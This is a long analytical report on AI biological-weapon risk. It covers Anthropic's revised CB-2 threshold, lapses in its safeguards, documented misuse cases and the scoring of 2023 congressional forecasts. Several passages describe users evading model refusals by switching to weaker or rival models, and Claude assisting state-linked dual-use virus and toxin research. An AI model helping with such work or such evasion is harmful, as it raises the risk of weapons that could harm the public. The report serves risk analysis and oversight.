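Anthropic judges a model's uplift against what people could do with only the best AI models of 2023. This prevents the threshold from moving as AI improves. If Anthropic compared each model with its predecessor, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model providing much uplift.

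Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern". If the obstacle to such weapons is a shortage of top specialists, a model that saves an ordinary team a lot of time may not bring a weapon any closer. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out two days later, Anthropic called the change a clarification and argued that its reasons for placing earlier models below the old threshold also applied to the new one.

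Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, replies that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and points out that the policy document itself calls the change a revision. The new wording assumes that top expertise is the only bottleneck that matters. But a model might help an ordinary team by speeding up many routine steps, or by letting it try many more designs, without replacing any particular expert. This might have counted as significant help under the February wording, but it probably would not count under the May wording.

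The difference matters for Mythos 5. Within two months of changing the threshold, Anthropic decided that the model was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the February definition. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic likewise said in its August Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

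Mythos 5 would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold. Significant help with parts of a project differs from significant help in producing and deploying a catastrophic weapon, and Anthropic could have argued that the model's poor judgement kept it below either version. But that argument would have been much harder to make under the old definition. Anthropic's claim that the two definitions lead to the same conclusion is plausible for earlier models but doubtful for Mythos 5.

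The August report also estimated the likelihood of a catastrophe involving novel weapons. By Zvi's account, Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each actor. Zvi reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to about ten such actors.

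The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Zvi thinks even the top may be too low, because laboratories have accidents and because actors who expect to succeed are more likely to try. The chance of success also depends on how much AI helps, which CB-2 is supposed to measure. Even a definite finding that a model had crossed CB-2 would therefore leave the likelihood of an attack very uncertain.

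### Would anything count as crossing CB-2?

Anthropic says it cannot specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It has published marks for individual exercises, such as the virus-recovery exercise with Mythos Preview, but has not said that any particular result would mean a model had reached CB-2. A forecasting question about CB-2 would therefore fail the clairvoyance test unless it were only about what Anthropic will announce.

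Developers have a reasonable case for this flexibility. Anthropic found that its best tests changed faster than its board could approve them, and a fixed test can trigger too early or miss a danger nobody had foreseen. For example, a rule tied to any of the early knowledge benchmarks would have triggered years before models could replace a leading specialist. But this flexibility also means that outsiders cannot tell whether a company applies the same standard to each new model.

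In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold. Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that this was probably correct, but thought the evaluation would be too shallow for stronger models. Anthropic's case relied mostly on the opinions of specialists, possibly fewer than ten, about the model's judgement and ideas. Only three specialists gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

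The reviewers also doubted that one of the automated tests, which asks for the design of RNA sequences, had drawn out the model's full ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The tokens cost about $50, while the human effort would cost $300 to $750 at the $150 to $250 an hour the reviewers estimated for a specialist. Equal spending is not necessarily the right comparison, but a malicious team with millions of dollars would spend more than $50. Running the test with larger budgets would show whether the score was still rising.

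No outside organisation appears to have checked the chemical and biological findings for Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version to test for other risks. The reviewers cited SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports as an example of what an assessor could do with access to unpublished evidence. Such a check matters more for CB-2 than for most thresholds, because a few experts' opinions can decide the outcome and Anthropic chooses the experts.

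Another objection, made by gentic.news, is that the difficulty of measuring CB-2 creates a bias towards "not crossed". A company that declares a crossing only when it has strong evidence, but runs too few tests to provide it, will keep finding that its models are below the threshold. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic's uncertainty about Opus 4 was enough to trigger the protections for known weapons. Its later uncertainty about Mythos 5 and 5.1 did not lead it to treat either model as having reached CB-2.

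Anthropic added protective measures aimed at novel weapons when it released Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, without waiting to determine whether the threshold had been reached. It kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. Anthropic justified this by arguing that sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Access to Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted people and organisations.

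If a model crosses the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of dangerous uses and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It had already done a good part of this without declaring that any model had crossed the threshold, which eases much of the practical worry about the lack of a declaration.

Security against theft is a bigger gap. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models past CB-2 at roughly SL4, the fourth of RAND's five levels of model security. Zvi notes that Anthropic still uses ASL-3 security, which is not designed to stop nation states. A thief who copied a model would get it without the classifiers or access controls. The decision that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 therefore mattered more for how well the industry ought to protect the model than for what customers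 could do with it.

Some critics propose warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 that would trigger action when a model removes one bottleneck, even if it cannot replace a top specialist. Google's alert threshold works on a similar principle. Intermediate levels would also give forecasters more events to predict, and tests could come closer to measuring them.

OpenAI also has a higher level, which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls Critical. In biology, this level includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. It is broader than Anthropic's current CB-2 because the model only has to enable an expert, not replace one, so the same model could be Critical at OpenAI and below CB-2 at Anthropic. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra still scored below OpenAI's provisional marks on all four of its biological design tests.

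### When safeguards were not working

Safeguards may not cover everyone from the date a company announces them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback from May 2025, when the company introduced the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through outside vendors and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging.

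Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from its own staff or from people hired to test the safeguards. Employees read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company concluded that other gaps like this were more likely than it had thought, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

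That correction came from a discovery about safeguards and did not change Anthropic's view of what the models could do. The risk rating rose although the February models were the same, so a forecaster who uses a company's risk ratings to track models' abilities could easily misread the correction.

### What the date of a declaration means

Within about three months in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each lost confidence that their newest models were below their thresholds. Anthropic was confident in February that Sonnet 3.7 was below its threshold, but in May it was no longer confident about Opus 4. OpenAI placed o3 below High in April and ChatGPT agent at High in July.

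Even in hindsight, the trial evidence does not show whether Opus 4 really had the ability when Anthropic acted. The novices in Active Site's trial that summer had Opus 4 among their models, but the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit from the models. Anthropic may have acted well before the ability arrived, or at about the right time.

A declaration can also come too late. Companies do their fullest testing shortly before release, and some models are never released. The August Risk Report disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. Weak elicitation can also miss an ability that users later discover. Companies can also rewrite a threshold they find inconvenient. Zvi expects developers to do this when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, and to add safeguards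 when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If that is right, the restrictions companies place on a model are better evidence of how dangerous they believe it is than their statements about whether it crossed a threshold.

Anthropic has not declared that any model has reached CB-2, but its confidence that none has clearly fell after the spring of 2026. Forecasts of when a model will cross the threshold should specify the policy version, because the February and May wordings could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

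## Recorded misuse of deployed models

Tests before release can show what a model can do, but not whether anyone will use it to work on a weapon. Developers can find some evidence of such use by monitoring their users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published such evidence.

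### Anthropic's five cases

The users were working scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, the company suspected that each either had a connection to a government or military in a restricted country or had deliberately hidden their location and identity.

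The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, meaning research that gives an organism new or stronger biological properties. Anthropic investigated further because they appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. The platform's developers regarded Claude's refusals as a problem for their customers, so they sent the refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

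In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged that the models provided mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. The project was at an early stage, but the researcher's data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus.

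In the third case, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, did much more, drafting an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system, and the model wrote both its central hypothesis and its experimental design. The classifiers allowed the work because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

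The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and both researchers presented their work largely as drug development. One built a collection of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports. The classifiers mostly did not intervene, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned these users for evading its regional restrictions, so it did not have to decide whether their research was dangerous.

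### What Anthropic could and could not establish

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers going to considerable trouble to use American models for work with both peaceful and military uses, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Some newspapers went further. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not established.

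Even a full record of someone's conversations with a model may not reveal what their research is for. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that users do not announce their plans. The researchers themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

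The five cases are also atypical, since Anthropic chose them as notable examples. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

For forecasters, the cases are more relevant to expert uplift than to novice uplift. The users already had training and institutional support, and at least some had access to laboratories, so they resemble the people described in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold much more than the beginners in Active Site's trial. The cases do not show that a model had reached CB-2, because drafting a grant application quickly is very different from replacing one of the world's leading specialists. None of the five cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

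The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Anthropic argues that its classifiers worked in the bird flu case because they limited the researcher to models that could do little. That seems right for Claude, but in the first case the platform responded to the same kind of block by switching to another company's model, so the block may have hindered the researchers very little.

Anthropic's findings on cyberattacks are much stronger than its findings on biological misuse. Investigators found victims, stolen data and working attack tools, and Anthropic could watch Claude carry out parts of the attacks. The company concluded that individual criminals were running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. A developer can't observe biological research in the same way, because the decisive work happens in a laboratory and the model receives only what the user types or uploads.

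### Disclosures about other companies' models

According to Pearl (2026), *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons. Specialists who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", and some answers gave instructions a high-school student could follow. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* adds that people made similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

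OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities. The company says it contacts law enforcement when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025, even though employees kept finding problematic answers.

These users may have included the novices that many forecasts are about, but the reports do not show how many were serious. People also ask such questions out of curiosity, for fiction or to test the chatbot. Even a user who gets an accurate answer may fail to make a weapon. In Active Site's trial, only about 5% of the novices with AI completed the three core tasks.

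OpenAI's threat reports have concentrated on other kinds of misuse. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024, with examples including state repression, scams, cyberattacks and covert propaganda. OpenAI found that these groups used AI to speed up familiar methods and had not gained new offensive abilities from its models. Dawn Bloxwich, who leads a Google DeepMind team that investigates suspicious activity, discusses the difficulty of separating harmful from beneficial biology in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, but gives no examples of misuse.

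### An armed group's use of chatbots

The most detailed account of a violent group using AI is about Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and does not concern biology. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members and published the results in July 2026. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both of the group's factions set up AI units. They used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, build explosives and maintain weapons. Former members described using AI at every stage of an operation, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

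The study matters for biological forecasts mainly because it shows that a group with violent intentions will adopt chatbots, train its members to use them and persist when a model refuses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that members switched between models until one answered. Most of this happened in 2024, and the companies say their safeguards have improved since.

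It is harder to tell how much the chatbots helped. Pearl describes one case in which fighters reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used them in a successful attack, but notes that a good book on motorcycling would probably have worked as well. Explosives and motorcycles are also familiar to such a group, so its success with them is little evidence of whether it could learn to grow and release a pathogen.

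### Whether an attack has happened

As of early December 2026, no AI-enabled biological attack is publicly known. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* also finds no public evidence that an AI agent, acting alone, has started a weapons project or released a pathogen. In The Irish Times, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety says a large biological incident could happen in the next year.

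US authorities said the main suspect in the May 2025 bombing of a Palm Springs fertility clinic had used an AI chat program to research explosives, according to NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025). They had said the same about the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas that January.

A less clear case is a lawsuit against OpenAI, described in Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. The husband alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him with a toxic plant. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence. Nobody alleges that she used a pathogen, so anyone writing a forecasting question about "biological attacks" would need to specify whether a plant poison counts.

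Some misuse may not be publicly known. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of a virus that already circulates could be hard to distinguish from a natural outbreak. Even if investigators identified an attack, they might not discover that AI had helped. Investigators in the Palm Springs case had the suspect's chat records, but such records may not exist for someone who runs a model on a private computer.

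### What developers cannot see

Each company sees only part of what its users do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) finds that threat actors seldom stick to one platform and may use different models for different stages of an operation. A developer might therefore see several harmless-looking requests without the one that would reveal their purpose. In Anthropic's first case, some of the platform's traffic also went through services that keep no record of conversations.

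Open-weight models are a larger gap because their developers receive no information about how people use downloaded copies. In another case from Anthropic's report, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on a local model. Banning the consultant stopped further engineering help but did not affect the system. Most biological design tools are also open-source and lack safeguards, according to Transformer, so their developers may never learn of misuse.

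This gap could widen as open-weight models improve. Pearl suggests that an uncensored model might have the abilities of a dangerous frontier model after perhaps two years. The four-to-eight-month lag in general ability suggests this could happen sooner.

The number of reported cases is a poor measure of how much misuse there is. It can rise because a company builds better classifiers, assigns more investigators or publishes more, and it can fall because users move to models that nobody monitors. A forecast that treated Anthropic's five cases as the start of a trend would mostly reflect how Anthropic monitors its models.

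These records also don't show what people would have achieved without AI. Anthropic estimated from reading the conversations that Claude gave mainly clerical help in the bird flu case, but nobody can observe the same researcher doing the same project without Claude.

### What three quiet years show

The absence of a known attack might seem to count strongly against the warnings of 2023. For large epidemics, it is very weak evidence. Take the two yearly risks from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reach certain abilities. The chance of three years without a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people is:

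- at 0.3% a year: (1 − 0.003)³ ≈ 99.1%
- at 1.5% a year: (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 95.6%

Three quiet years are very likely under either figure, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 49.1%. It would take about 57 quiet years for the lower figure to become twice as likely as the higher one.

Even this overstates the evidence if models gained the relevant abilities only recently. Suppose the annual risk was 0.3% for two years and rose to 1.5% in the third. The chance of no epidemic over the three years would then be 97.9%, and the probability of the higher-risk account would fall only to 49.7%.

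The years without an epidemic count against extreme forecasts. If the yearly risk were 50%, for example, the chance of three years without an epidemic would be only 12.5%. But the yearly risk would have to exceed 63% for that chance to fall below 5%.

Smaller events would be more informative because they should happen more often. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a biological attack that injures anyone is either 10% or 50%, also a fivefold difference. The chance of three years without an attack would be 73% at the lower rate and 12.5% at the higher one, so someone who began by considering the two rates equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of only about 15%.

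Failed attempts and serious plots are probably even more common, so a good record of them could help forecasters tell different levels of risk apart much sooner. AI companies hold some of that information, but US law does not generally require them to report it to the authorities, according to IBTimes UK.

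## Forecasts given to Congress and how they fared

Amodei told the Senate that models might become able to supply what an attacker lacks, and he attached a date and a condition to that forecast. He did not forecast an attack, which is another reason the absence of a known attack is weak evidence about his warning. Most others who have raised the subject in Congress gave no date.

### What Amodei told the Senate

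On 25 July 2023 Amodei told a Judiciary subcommittee about a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The study tested whether the models available at the time could fill in these steps. They could fill in some, "but incompletely and unreliably", which Amodei called the first signs of risk. He deliberately kept his public account general, gave no figures and offered senators private briefings.

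He said a "straightforward extrapolation" of the trend to the systems Anthropic expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, unless someone put appropriate guardrails and mitigations in place. That could give many more people the technical capability for a large-scale attack. Counting from the hearing, the forecast covers July 2025 to July 2026.

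Amodei was less careful when he spoke. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that his opening statement left out the condition about guardrails. Later he said the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". When Senator Josh Hawley asked what Congress should do, Amodei said, "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024." He also brought the condition back, warning of "a really bad time" if nothing restrained what people could do with AI.

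These versions differ in strength. Many people would call a 20% chance of a catastrophe substantial, but "likely" normally means more than 50%. The calendar years also extend the period to the end of 2026.

Some newspapers made the forecast sound even more certain. The Washington Times (2023) reported Anthropic as warning that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons". IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* said Amodei had "predicted" that malicious actors could use AI to help develop such weapons within two or three years, although it also quoted his warning of "a bad time" if nothing restrained AI systems. Other outlets kept more of the uncertainty. Fox News wrote that AI "could be just a few years away" from giving people this ability, and Reuters included Amodei's point that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon.

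The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, also simplified the forecast when he told the witnesses that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away. Of the three witnesses, only Amodei gave a date for biological misuse in his opening statement.

### The arithmetic behind two to three years

In his written testimony, Amodei gave the growth rates behind his extrapolation. He proposed roughly measuring the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the chips' speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

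If chip speed doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, each year. The slowest and fastest combinations are therefore:

- slow: 2 × 1.41 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year
- fast: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

This growth compounds, so the range widens quickly. The total is 32 to 400 times the starting level after two years, and about 180 to 8,000 times after three.

An 8,000-fold increase does not make a model 8,000 times as capable. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, ability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling adds the same amount. Their average figure for that relationship gives a rough translation into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), starting from GPT-4's score of 126:

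| Date | Growth since July 2023 | Implied best ECI score | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 32 to 400 times | 140 to 150 | o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August |
| July 2026 | 180 to 8,000 times | 147 to 162 | The trend of 14 points a year gives about 161 |

Amodei's assumptions about general progress therefore held up well, with models finishing near the top of his range. His two hardware rates combine to give growth of 2.8 to 10 times a year, and Ho and colleagues' figures imply that training compute actually grew about 4.5 times a year. He seems to have underestimated algorithmic progress. He assumed a doubling each year, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of about six, with a very wide margin of error. That uncertainty also affects the conversion to ECI points, so the table is only a rough check.

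But the calculation does not produce a date for biological risk, because Amodei did not say how much more powerful than the models of 2023 a system must be before it can fill in all the missing pieces. The table below uses three possible values for that increase.

| Increase needed | Arrival at the slow rate | Arrival at the fast rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times | July 2025 | September 2024 |
| 1,000 times | July 2027 | November 2025 |
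| 1,000,000 times | July 2031 | March 2028 |

Depending on the size of the increase required, the same growth rates put the danger anywhere from 2024 to 2031. Amodei's "two to three years" fits only if the required increase is between about 30 and 8,000 times, and nothing in the published testimony supports that range over a higher one. The study had found that models could do some of the steps, but badly. It may also have given Anthropic private reasons to think the remaining gap was small, for example if each new model had filled in noticeably more steps than the last. Outsiders can check Amodei's growth rates, but they would need those results to check his date.

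Amodei's testimony also doesn't specify what the missing pieces are. The study was about knowledge, and a user could get all the necessary knowledge from a model and still fail in the laboratory. But Amodei went on to speak of the capability to conduct an attack, which takes much more than knowledge. People who disagree about whether he was right are often applying different standards, with some judging whether models can supply the knowledge and others whether people can use them to conduct an attack.

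### Scoring the forecast

The table compares the forecast with the four events that could count as the arrival of the capability.

| Event | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A model outscores experts on a biology test | Google released a model that beat the median virologist in February 2024, and o3 outscored 94% of virologists in April 2025 | Right about the direction, but too cautious about the date |
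| Novices do measurably better in a laboratory trial | Active Site's trial in the summer of 2025 found no significant gain in completing the core tasks | Too early for the models of mid-2025, and untested for those of 2026 |
| A developer decides that a model has reached a threshold, or may have | Anthropic acted in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 | About right |
| Someone carries out an AI-enabled biological attack | No known case by July 2026 | Wrong as the firmest press accounts put it, but Amodei did not forecast this |

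The test scores are the most favourable evidence for Amodei's forecast, but they fall short of what he described. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the kind of specialised troubleshooting knowledge his study covered, and models outscored the typical expert only seven months after he testified. However, o3 scored 44%, which means it answered more than half the questions incorrectly and had not filled in *all* the pieces.

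The companies' decisions match his dates closely. Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 two months before the forecast period opened, and OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology eight days before. These decisions are limited evidence that the forecast was right, because both developers said they were acting as a precaution. Anthropic is also the forecaster's own company and acted under a policy it had written. OpenAI's decision is better evidence because OpenAI is a competitor, although it relied on similar tests.

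Laboratory results are less favourable. Active Site's trial ended just after the period began, and its participants had access to models with the safety classifiers switched off. Only 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, far fewer than would be expected if the models could supply everything a novice lacked. The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, but a benefit of that size would still leave novices without much of what they need.

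The most direct test of Amodei's wording was the virus-recovery exercise that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine months into the forecast period. None of the trained biologists working with Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, wrote a complete procedure. They had only 16 hours, and a team with more time might have done better.

Anthropic first stated plainly in September 2026 that a model had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. That was two months after the forecast of "two to three years" had run out, but within the calendar years Amodei gave Hawley.

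Taken literally, the forecast probably gave too early a date. It was much more accurate as a forecast of when developers could no longer rule out the danger, which may have been more useful for Congress to know in 2023 because legislators needed time to act.

The forecast's score also depends on the probability he attached to it. Suppose the capability did not arrive by July 2026. If "substantial risk" meant 20%, the Brier score is 0.2², or 0.04, which is good. If "likely" meant 70%, the score is 0.7², or 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50%. The written and spoken versions of the same warning would therefore score very differently, and one outcome is not enough to tell whether either probability was well judged.

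Anthropic's September 2026 report of scientists using Claude for worrying research also does not settle whether Amodei's forecast came true, because he had warned about people who lacked expertise, and these scientists had a lot of it.

### The condition about guardrails

Amodei's written forecast was about what would happen without appropriate guardrails, and it is debatable whether such guardrails were in place. By July 2026, the leading developers screened conversations for biological misuse and restricted access to some of their strongest models. If those measures count as appropriate guardrails, the forecast does not apply to what happened next.

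But Amodei had also told the senators that private action was not enough. He wanted Congress to require safety tests for every new model, including tests by outsiders, and to stop developers from releasing models that failed. Congress did not do this. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord the heads of the main AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 was voluntary and relied largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. The country therefore had only some of the guardrails Amodei asked for in 2023.

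The forecast's score depends on which interpretation is used. If company safeguards were enough to satisfy the condition, a quiet three years might mean that the safeguards worked or that there was never much danger, and the record cannot show which. If the safeguards were not enough, the forecast did apply, and the capability should have appeared within the forecast period.

Testing models with their safeguards removed avoids much of this problem. Open-weight models offer another test, because Amodei warned in 2023 that bad actors might repurpose open-source models if powerful enough ones became available. Open-weight models trail closed models by roughly four to eight months in general ability, so those of July 2026 were probably about as capable as closed models from the previous winter, and therefore more capable than Claude Opus 4, which had worried Anthropic in 2025. No published laboratory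 trial appears to have given novices one of these models with its safeguards removed, although such a trial would come close to the situation Amodei described.

A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy two months after the hearing, and later said the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers. If those classifiers stopped an attack, the warning was useful but now looks exaggerated because the attack never happened. Nobody can measure how often that happened, so it would be a mistake to give Amodei credit for it, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the lack of attacks as a failed prediction.

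### Other witnesses in 2023

Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, testified to a Senate committee in March 2023, four months before Amodei. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he said the United States was unprepared for several uses of AI, including "the design of advanced biological weapons". He recommended more spending on biodefence because AI might help design pathogens much more destructive than natural ones.

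Matheny gave no date or probability, so his warning cannot be proved wrong. It also concerned a different danger from Amodei's, since designing an improved pathogen is a task for experts. Progress since then has been in the direction he warned about, although the working viruses that specialists have designed with AI infect bacteria, not people. RAND's own study of attack planning, published ten months after Matheny testified, found no measurable effect from the models available at the time. That result does not contradict his warning, because the study did not test pathogen design.

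He also said that AI threats lack the usual signs that let intelligence agencies distinguish harmful from harmless use, and this claim has held up. Anthropic had this problem in 2026, when it could read scientists' conversations with Claude but still could not tell what their research was for.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who helped to develop modern AI, testified alongside Amodei. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he argued that people could already use AI systems to cause harm intentionally, and that a much broader range of non-experts "would now have these capabilities", including help with biological or chemical weapons. Later evidence does not support so strong a claim about 2023. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 with students and biologists, the gains were small and not statistically significant. Bengio's claim that future systems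 would increase the danger was better supported.

Bengio's dates were for human-level AI, meaning systems at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks. He expected it within "a few years to a couple of decades" and told the senators that research is impossible to predict. His range runs to about 2043, so nobody can score it yet. Such a wide range would have been little help to a legislator deciding whether to act that year, although it may have been a more honest account of what anyone knew.

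In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, mostly discussed how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. He argued that regulators should force companies to withdraw any system that breaks certain rules, and gave helping terrorists build a biological weapon as one example of a violation. He said the threat of a recall would give companies a strong incentive to understand how their systems work. This recommendation contains no forecast to score.

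In November 2023 the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby asked a Senate subcommittee for a rapid assessment of whether President Biden's executive order on AI dealt adequately with the most serious biological risks, or whether Congress needed to act soon. Such an assessment might have made later forecasts easier to check. Inglesby also wanted developers of high-risk models to test them for dangerous uses, and a government agency to audit the models.

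### Hearings in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, five months into the period Amodei's forecast covered, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology. Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave a much more cautious account than Amodei had. In *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, Pannu (2025) told the members that some language models now outperformed expert virologists on a test. But she wrote that AI "may play an increasing role" in serious biological risks "in the coming years", which suggests she did not think models had already filled in every missing piece.

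Pannu's evidence was mixed. The best models beat most human experts on a set of tasks that included running robotic laboratory equipment and designing DNA fragments, and the code they wrote worked in a real laboratory. In tests of whether AI agents could work as independent computational biologists, they still needed significant development. She also said that the latest language models refuse questions about designing biological weapons, obtaining materials for them and releasing them.

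Pannu wrote that the risks from biological design models are neglected relative to those from language models. Developers often released design models without basic safety checks, and experts had no shared understanding of which abilities would be dangerous. Current models had "significant performance limitations", but future ones, combined with AI agents and laboratory work, might help people design new pandemic pathogens. She gave no date for this. She asked Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the authority to define which biological models need oversight, and to review the list at least every six months. Because she expected the relevant abilities to keep changing, regular reviews were probably a better response than a single predicted date.

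Another witness, Mr McKnight, spoke mainly about detection. In excerpts published in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, he describes taking samples at places such as airports and using AI to judge whether the DNA in them has been engineered. Such tools affect an attack's chance of success, which a forecast of model capability does not cover.

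Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the hearing's priorities about which dangers deserve attention first. Pallone (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery of Ranking Member Frank Pallone, Jr*, began by attacking Republican cuts to health insurance. His objection didn't contradict anything Pannu said.

The language in Congress became more definite in July 2026, when Senator Maria Cantwell said at a hearing that AI "can design viruses, toxins, biological weapons", according to her office's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Published experiments support her claim for viruses that infect bacteria, but they do not show that AI can design a working biological weapon. The witness she was questioning, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, argued more narrowly that government biologists and weapons experts should test models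 before release, because he thought a voluntary system was too weak for risks of this size.

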